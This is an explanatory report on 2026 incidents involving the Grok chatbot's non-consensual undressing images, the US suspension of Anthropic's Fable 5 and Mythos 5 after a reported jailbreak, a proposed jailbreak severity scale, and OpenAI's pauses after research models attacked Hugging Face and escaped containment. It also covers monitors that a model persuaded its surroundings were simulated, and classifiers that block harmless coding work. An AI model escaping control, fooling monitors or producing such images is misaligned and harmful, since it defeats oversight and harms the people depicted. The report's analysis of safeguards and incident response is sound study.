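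In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts, according to a plan listed by Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding against X, which it must do before any final decision. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom then set aside its questions about children's access to harmful content to focus on illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters had reported that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

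The European Commission's case falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". These are strong grounds for a finding against X, but the Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, more than ten months after it opened the case. AI Forensics also interprets the Act as not covering Grok's website and app.

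Some victims have gone to court instead. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images. Musk has denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made by Grok, according to *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026). Clubic reports that SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

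### Which measure worked best

| Measure | Days after 31 December | Harm stopped | Lawful use lost | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber limit on X | 8–9 | Perhaps three quarters of the images on X | All image-making on X for people who don't pay | Subscribe, or use the app |
| Ban on undressing edits on X | 14 | Most of the rest on X, but little in the app | Very little | Reword the request, or use the app |
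| National block | 10–16 | Much of the misuse inside the country, but none from abroad | Every other use of Grok | VPN |
| Investigation | 12 (Ofcom), 26 (Commission) | None directly | None | None needed |

Restricting the harmful edits was the best of these measures, and X could have done it much earlier. With the illustrative numbers used at the start, a restriction has to prevent more than 92% of the harm to beat a full suspension when a fault is certain. The restrictions on X may have prevented that much if the 96% estimate is about right, but they probably did not if we include the images that people made in the app instead of on X. xAI could have closed this gap by applying the same rule to every version of Grok.

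The investigations may have helped indirectly. X introduced its subscriber limit around Ofcom's deadline, and it banned undressing edits two days after Ofcom opened the formal case and three or four days after the first national blocks. Government pressure and the public outcry probably both hastened these steps, but the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

X could also have switched off all image editing on the platform for a week with little disruption to users, because the one-click editing feature was only days old when the surge began and hardly anyone depended on it. The company may have had more to lose commercially. In June, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relayed a report that adult content made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that content is presumably lawful, but its share of traffic gives the company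 a reason to keep its restrictions narrow.

### Free expression

Musk and Nigel Farage, the leader of the party Reform UK, argued that banning X in Britain would be an attack on free speech, according to Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026). This is a serious objection to blocking the whole platform, because people use X to follow the news and argue about politics, and almost none of that involves editing photos to undress people. Ofcom says it would rarely ask for a block, partly because of the effect on free expression.

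The objection is much weaker against disabling only the edits that undress people, because users could still say whatever they liked about a woman on X without the platform's own chatbot undressing her. Some of these edits are legitimate, such as a bikini picture of oneself or a joke about a politician. But only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed a recognisable public figure, so political satire can't have been a large part of what Grok was producing.

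Defenders of quick action can also reply that the harm was visible, since the original photo, the request and the altered picture often appeared in the same thread on X. By contrast, a regulator looking at six blood clots has to ask whether the vaccine caused them, and Michigan's doctors could not tell which sepsis alerts were wrong. Sharing intimate images of someone without consent was already a crime in Britain, and creating or requesting them became one too on 6 February. An investigation still had to decide whether X had broken its legal duties and what it should pay, but X did not need those answers to switch off the edits.

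Some images cannot be judged just by looking at them, because they may not show whether the person consented or is over 18. That is a good reason to be careful before punishing a particular user. But a temporary limit on image editing does not require judging each image, and a user whose harmless edit is blocked can make it elsewhere or wait.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban was added by an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Because the AI Act regulates AI systems as products, the ban could apply to a standalone website or app that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

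Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. X already had to assess the risks of Grok on its platform, but it left Grok out of its reports and has so far faced no penalty. This is a fair criticism in X's case, but stricter enforcement of the Digital Services Act would not have covered images that people made privately in Grok's app. The ban will help victims more if authorities test chatbots such as Grok themselves, because outsiders cannot count images that are not posted publicly.

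## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department had a report that researchers had got round a safeguard, with no known victims, and users lost access about a day after officials received it. Britain and the EU, by contrast, left Grok running while they investigated, although they had counts of millions of images.

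Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying system and differ mainly in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems, under the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests that look dangerous. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

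### From release to return

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon gives officials a report on a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
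| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The department allows approved US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with chips and computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night and the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

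The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source at Anthropic said the company was told of a "national security threat" on the 1 p.m. call but was given no details. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The accounts differ on how much Anthropic knew, but in all of them it had some chance to take Fable 5 down itself. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the jailbreak.

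Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes another person close to the company, who said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release. But an executive order of 2 June had called for a new review process for such models, and Anthropic launched before that process existed. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that this added to the administration's frustration.

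### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, or software flaws that an attacker could use. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It added that nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

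Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all of which Anthropic describes as less capable, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had got only requests in its "safety margin" past the classifiers. These requests are probably harmless, but the classifiers block them as a precaution.

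The company had a strong incentive to reach this conclusion, since it had just lost its best product and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anyone with the report could repeat the tests, but very few people had it. The tests also show only that other models could match what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers, not what a determined attacker might have got from Fable 5 by taking the same approach further.

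The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who believes she is the only independent expert to have read the report. Anthropic asked her to review it. She says Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. In her view, Fable 5 did what defenders do every day. She went further than Anthropic, arguing that this was not a bypass of the safeguards and that any fix would make the model worse at repairing software.

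Moussouris's review supports Anthropic's account on the main point, but she based it on reading the report and does not describe rerunning the experiments. She also already had a firm view of export controls, having spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive security work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Moussouris acknowledges that these colleagues had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was.

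The Commerce Department has its own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the department, because the original safeguards were in place when it issued the order. However, Anthropic is the only public source for the assessment. Three days before the order, Miller (2026) reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the National Cyber Director had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Strong safeguards can also have a weakness, and Anthropic does not report what CAISI thought of the one that Amazon described.

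### Why the government acted

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter. Reuters, which saw a copy, reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He gave no evidence for this risk, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

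Outside the letter, Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and called the order a reluctant last resort. One official told Axios that the government did not consider other models the same kind of threat because none had reached Mythos's level. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised the subject with the company.

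According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. The government may well have had results from its tests before the launch. But Amazon's report arrived on Thursday evening and the order went out the next afternoon, so any evaluation of that report took less than a day.

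The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. If the worry was that strangers could unlock Fable 5, taking Mythos 5 away from the people defending hospitals and banks did not address it. A fear of espionage among the vetted partners would explain the decision better, but no official has described such a case.

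Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was contesting that label in court when the order came. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, while Sacks denied any connection with the dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and the public evidence doesn't establish the motive.

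### The case for acting first

Anthropic's own claims about Mythos 5 are a good reason to take the report seriously. If the model can outdo nearly every human expert at breaking into software, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters, then only the filters keep those abilities from the public. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that British government testers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, as Anthropic itself disclosed. No tester had found a universal one. On the Friday afternoon, nobody could be sure how widely Amazon's method would work, and the damage from a major cyberattack may be irreversible.

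Even some opponents of the order accept that the government needs the power to suspend a model. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi concludes that there was no jailbreak and calls the episode about as stupid as it could have been. But thezvi also argues that the White House must be able to have a model like Fable 5 taken offline for a good reason, that it deserves some deference when it declares an emergency, and that Anthropic should have complied when asked. Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds it unacceptably risky.

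Officials could be almost certain that the bypass worked, but they did not know whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. The decision rule set out earlier helps with these two separate uncertainties. Suppose that misuse through the bypass would do 100 units of harm a day, but attackers could do 95 of those units with other models. A suspension that prevents the other 5 units but causes 10 units of harm a day is a mistake, even though the fault is real. If there is also a chance that the bypass opens up everything Mythos 5 can do, which would add 1,000 units of harm a day, the suspension is worthwhile when that chance is above 0.5%.

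On the evening of 12 June, an official could reasonably have put the chance higher than that. But testers could quickly have learned much more by trying the method on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do, and each failed attempt would have lowered the estimate. The argument for acting first therefore supports a suspension of a few days with a fixed review date. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and Fable 5 stayed offline for about 18 days.

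Narrower measures were available. CNAS lists fixing the jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, and limiting access to people whose identity the company has verified. It reserves a full cut-off for the highest risks. Anthropic could also have sent every security-related request to an older model while it investigated. That might have missed some uses of the jailbreak, but it would have left Fable 5 available for most other work.

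Anthropic's main objection is that a narrow jailbreak isn't enough reason to suspend a model, because every developer's models have such jailbreaks. It says the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. The company benefits from this argument, but independent sources agree with the premise. CNAS calls such weaknesses fundamental to machine learning. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by a scientist at the US standards institute that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A regulator that suspends a model whenever somebody gets round a safeguard will eventually suspend all of them, so it has to consider what each jailbreak allows people to do.

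The secrecy may also do lasting damage. Amazon's finding was in effect a near-miss report. It was the first to draw a strong government response, and it led to the suspension of a whole product on evidence the public never saw. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government as a result. To avoid the same problem, the aviation regulator limits the use of near-miss reports as grounds for punishment.

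### Is using a model an export?

Export controls normally stop a company from sending sensitive goods or technical knowledge abroad without a licence. Kessler's bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before.

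The controls applied to people inside the United States through the rule on *deemed exports*, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company would have needed to fix the fault. US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic could not tell which users they were.

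Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from all countries, including allies. The second provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

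It is less clear whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The user receives text, while the model's weights and code stay on the company's servers. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release of a technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein points out that it did so because the controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of online software.

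The department has two plausible replies. The first is that someone could copy a model through *distillation*, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an expert can slowly reconstruct the human-readable original from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat a controlled release when the possibility of reconstruction does not have that effect for code.

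The second reply is that a dangerous answer from a model may itself be controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop certain restricted items. Just Security similarly argues that an adversary who can get weapons-related code by asking doesn't need the model's weights. This seems to be the department's better argument, but it would justify controlling particular outputs, while Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole.

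Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, while the Harvard essay calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. The department has its strongest legal case for controlling the weights, which both Rozenshtein and the essay accept as technology. A control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's staff but no ordinary users. Anthropic complied with the order immediately, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

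### Congress and other governments

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide on restoring access and by what criteria. Any operator or regulator should be able to answer these questions on the day it suspends a system.

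Kessler answered one of their questions in July when he told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that no other departments had reviewed the order. He said that "is informed" letters did not require such a review, unlike export licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also examine. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

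Kessler also said companies now knew that the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. That path is officially voluntary, and the executive order rules out mandatory licensing. Later in June, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. A developer that has seen Fable 5 taken offline in one evening may not feel free to refuse such a request.

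Reactions abroad were mostly about dependence on American technology. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it went offline. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised the episode before the G7 as a warning about this dependence.

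According to Lawfare, competitors also responded to the order. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use models with published weights so that they would control their own access. If many organisations follow this advice, governments will be less able to quickly stop people from using a dangerous model.

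### The terms of return

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use it, including their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the number of approved organisations at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained off because Anthropic could not vet the general public as it could these organisations. Limiting Mythos 5 to approved organisations was sensible, and the department could probably have started with that restriction, since Anthropic already knew who its partners were.

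Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick gave three commitments by Anthropic as the reason: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

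The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that this leaves Anthropic with no criteria for what would bring the controls back, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also notes that the detailed terms are secret. Only the government and Anthropic can therefore check whether the terms are being met. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, published its conditions for ChatGPT with a deadline for each, so outsiders could check which ones OpenAI had met.

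The most concrete change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company has not published how many more, but even a small increase would affect many users, since nearly all coding requests are harmless.

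Users found Fable 5 too restrictive even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent academic papers on jailbreak scoring for an article, Opus 4.8 answered instead. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the false alarms mainly affect people who repair software, because most of their work is debugging. Large organisations can apply for Mythos 5, but most small ones will never qualify.

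The suspension ended with a new classifier to block a reported jailbreak that Anthropic and the only known outside reviewer both considered harmless. If they were right, the classifier has a daily downside and almost no benefit. Even if the government was right and the classifier fixes a real vulnerability, it doesn't address the jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

### Customers and cyber defenders

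The suspension did limited harm to ordinary customers because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most people could go back to the one they had used the week before. Businesses had more trouble if their software switched to the newest model automatically or if they had already connected Fable 5 to internal tools.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised such businesses to trace every route by which their systems could call either model, because a sales platform or coding tool might still be sending requests to a suspended model through a supplier. A company with foreign employees also had to find out which of those employees could reach the models indirectly, because the licence requirement might apply to the company too. Switching to Opus 4.8 restored service, but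 a bank or hospital might first have to repeat its own checks on the replacement.

Contracts rarely covered an 18-day suspension. They usually give customers credits for an outage of a few hours, and sometimes let them end the contract after one much longer than 18 days. Spencer Fane recommends remedies that grow with the length of a suspension, starting with notice and reduced fees, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to end the contract. It also suggests requiring suppliers to show in advance that they can substitute another model, and to tell customers about any threatened government order. Neither the June order nor the terms on which the models returned required anyone to warn customers.

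No one seems to have measured the losses. Economists could study Italy's ChatGPT block by comparing Italians with people in neighbouring countries, but Fable 5 went offline everywhere at once, which left no unaffected country for comparison. Anthropic also suffered a less visible loss. According to Bove, as the company prepared to list its shares, it faced a continuing risk that the government might turn its models off again.

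The harm to defenders is the most worrying because it works against the purpose of the order. Mythos 5's partners were using it to find and fix flaws before attackers found them, and each day without it probably left some flaws open longer. They may have been able to use the preview version of Mythos released earlier in the year instead. Attackers still had GPT-5.5 and foreign models, as Moussouris notes. Nobody has shown that the suspension stopped an attack, and the government has not claimed that it did. It may have prevented one that would have left no public trace, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it stopped none.

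### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the dispute arose because Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

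A jailbreak gets points on four measures, and the total gives its level. If it scores zero for capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. The assessor can raise the result, for instance if no fix is possible soon, but can't lower it. The last column below roughly applies these measures to Amazon's finding, using what Anthropic and Moussouris have made public.

| Measure | Question | Amazon's finding |
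|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Moderate, because some of the work was manual |
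| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | High, because it was simple and soon in the press |

On Anthropic's evidence, the finding is therefore CJS-0, regardless of its scores on the other three measures. If the government could show even a small capability gain, those scores would count and the level would probably rise above zero. The result depends on a comparison with other models, and the government published nothing about that comparison.

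Measuring against existing tools is reasonable, because suspending a model does little good if attackers can use another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in 2021, before it was public, would have been serious, but the same behaviour today scores zero because every scanner can detect it. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4.

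This approach works poorly when several companies release similar models. If three models can all help with the same dangerous task, a jailbreak of one adds nothing to what people can already do with the other two, so each company can report a score of zero. The public would be safer if all three companies fixed the problem, but the scale gives none of them a reason to go first. Each release also raises the baseline, so the same dangerous ability will score lower each year.

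Another limitation is that scoring takes time. Someone has to run the comparison before there is a score, so a regulator who has just received a report may have to decide on an interim measure without one. This makes the scale more useful for deciding whether to continue a suspension than whether to start one. Anthropic has set up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and promises to begin preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity.

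Experience with CVSS, a similar scoring system that security teams have long used for software flaws, suggests further problems. Resilient Cyber describes research in which fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity worked no better than picking them at random. The score does not reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what the affected system does. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on it. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on the system, since the same prompt is much less dangerous in a customer service bot than in an agent with access to a power company's servers.

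Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the standard, because AI companies would otherwise be grading faults in their own products. It favours OWASP, a non-profit security organisation developing a broader scoring system, which the article's author helped to found. CNAS wants the government to do the grading. Its version also has four measures, and the main addition is *depth*, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on many companies' models and match the response to the risk. This testing would have answered the central question about Amazon's finding without relying on Anthropic.

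In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of the detailed rules for its scale and asked for criticism. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. No final version of the scale seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

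## OpenAI's pauses of its own training and testing in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its own training and testing after some of its research models reached outside systems in July 2026, including those of Hugging Face, and again after another gained limited internet access on 20 September. The public could not yet use these models, unlike Fable 5, which Anthropic had suspended earlier that summer after three days of public use.

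A model can be more dangerous before release than after, because developers often test it without the safeguards they add to the product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July incident. The people at risk also differ, because a ChatGPT user can stop using a faulty model, while the owner of a website that a research model attacks may not know the model exists.

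### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face and moved to shut it down, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). It then stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could safely resume.

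OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn dates this pause to late July, so it had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the July attack, and OpenAI based this restriction on a test of what the model could do.

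| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| After 20 July | Stops advanced models on research jobs that can run code or reach the internet |
| Late July to August | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | Pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announces the two-week pause and keeps its largest run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the largest run |
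| 20 September | Stops one run, then pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
| 1 October | Resumes |

In its voluntary safety policy, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In practice, some Astra training and testing continued under the stricter rules. OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in the same post that declared its safeguards good enough for release, so Astra was never officially at the Critical level without safeguards that the company had approved.

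OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI was also rewriting the policy that August, while the case of Astra was testing the policy's limits.

### Nearly three hours on 20 September

In September, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed after its monitoring system had raised an alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report. The system raised the alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Detection took less than a tenth of the total time, which was about two hours and 50 minutes.

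The delay also seems to have broken a rule that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. The run should therefore have ended after about 45 minutes, but it continued for about two more hours. It is unclear why nobody intervened sooner. Staff may not have checked because they believed an automatic system had already stopped the run, but this is a guess.

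After manually stopping the run, OpenAI also paused training and evaluations of its most capable models, along with any use of those models with tools. It is unclear from the public accounts how long after the manual stop OpenAI decided on this wider pause. OpenAI revealed it on Friday 25 September, five days after the incident.

No report describes serious damage from the September access, so it was close to a near miss. Yet OpenAI paused more work than it had after an attack in July. The larger pause makes sense because this was the first unauthorised access the company had reported since announcing its improvements in August. Those improvements had left a gap, and OpenAI could not know how many others remained. California's regulator had a similar reason to act when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again after a software fix.

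OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, as it had with the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025. It planned to start over and train a replacement, with changes meant to make it behave better.

### Faster alerts and faster stops

In the layered monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. The second 30-minute limit, for dismissing the alert, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue.

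Pausing a run by default is sensible under the decision rule used for released systems, because a pause of a few hours does little harm compared with letting a real escape continue. Training runs are also easier to restart than a public service, because developers save copies of the model during training and can resume from one of them.

In November OpenAI announced a way to stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Its monitoring also halts a job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If staff had given such an order when they acknowledged the September alert, and the system had worked, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes. If they had first used the full 30 minutes allowed for checking, it would have ended after about 46 minutes.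 The 35 seconds matter much less than how quickly someone gives the order and whether the shutdown works, which it did not in September.

A pause also depends on monitors raising an alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI's earlier research found that monitoring a model's written reasoning "does not eliminate all misbehavior" and can teach a model to hide its intentions. When Anthropic later ran new monitors over records of its own test incidents, the ones that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the worst case, because the model had persuaded them that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught this behaviour reliably.

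### What OpenAI required before restarting

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own system again to look for others. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training now runs without internet access.

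The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without realising that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, which they have now done. This is the best-documented benefit of either pause, because Brotli's developers have published a record of the flaw.

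Finding flaws is more reassuring than finding none, but it doesn't show how many are left. OpenAI had also attacked its own research systems during the August pause, and a model still escaped in September. Waiting for another escape is a slow test, because even if escapes continued at an average rate of one every two months, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the next two months. Outsiders could judge any improvement only if OpenAI also published a measure of exposure, such as the number of hours models spend running code.

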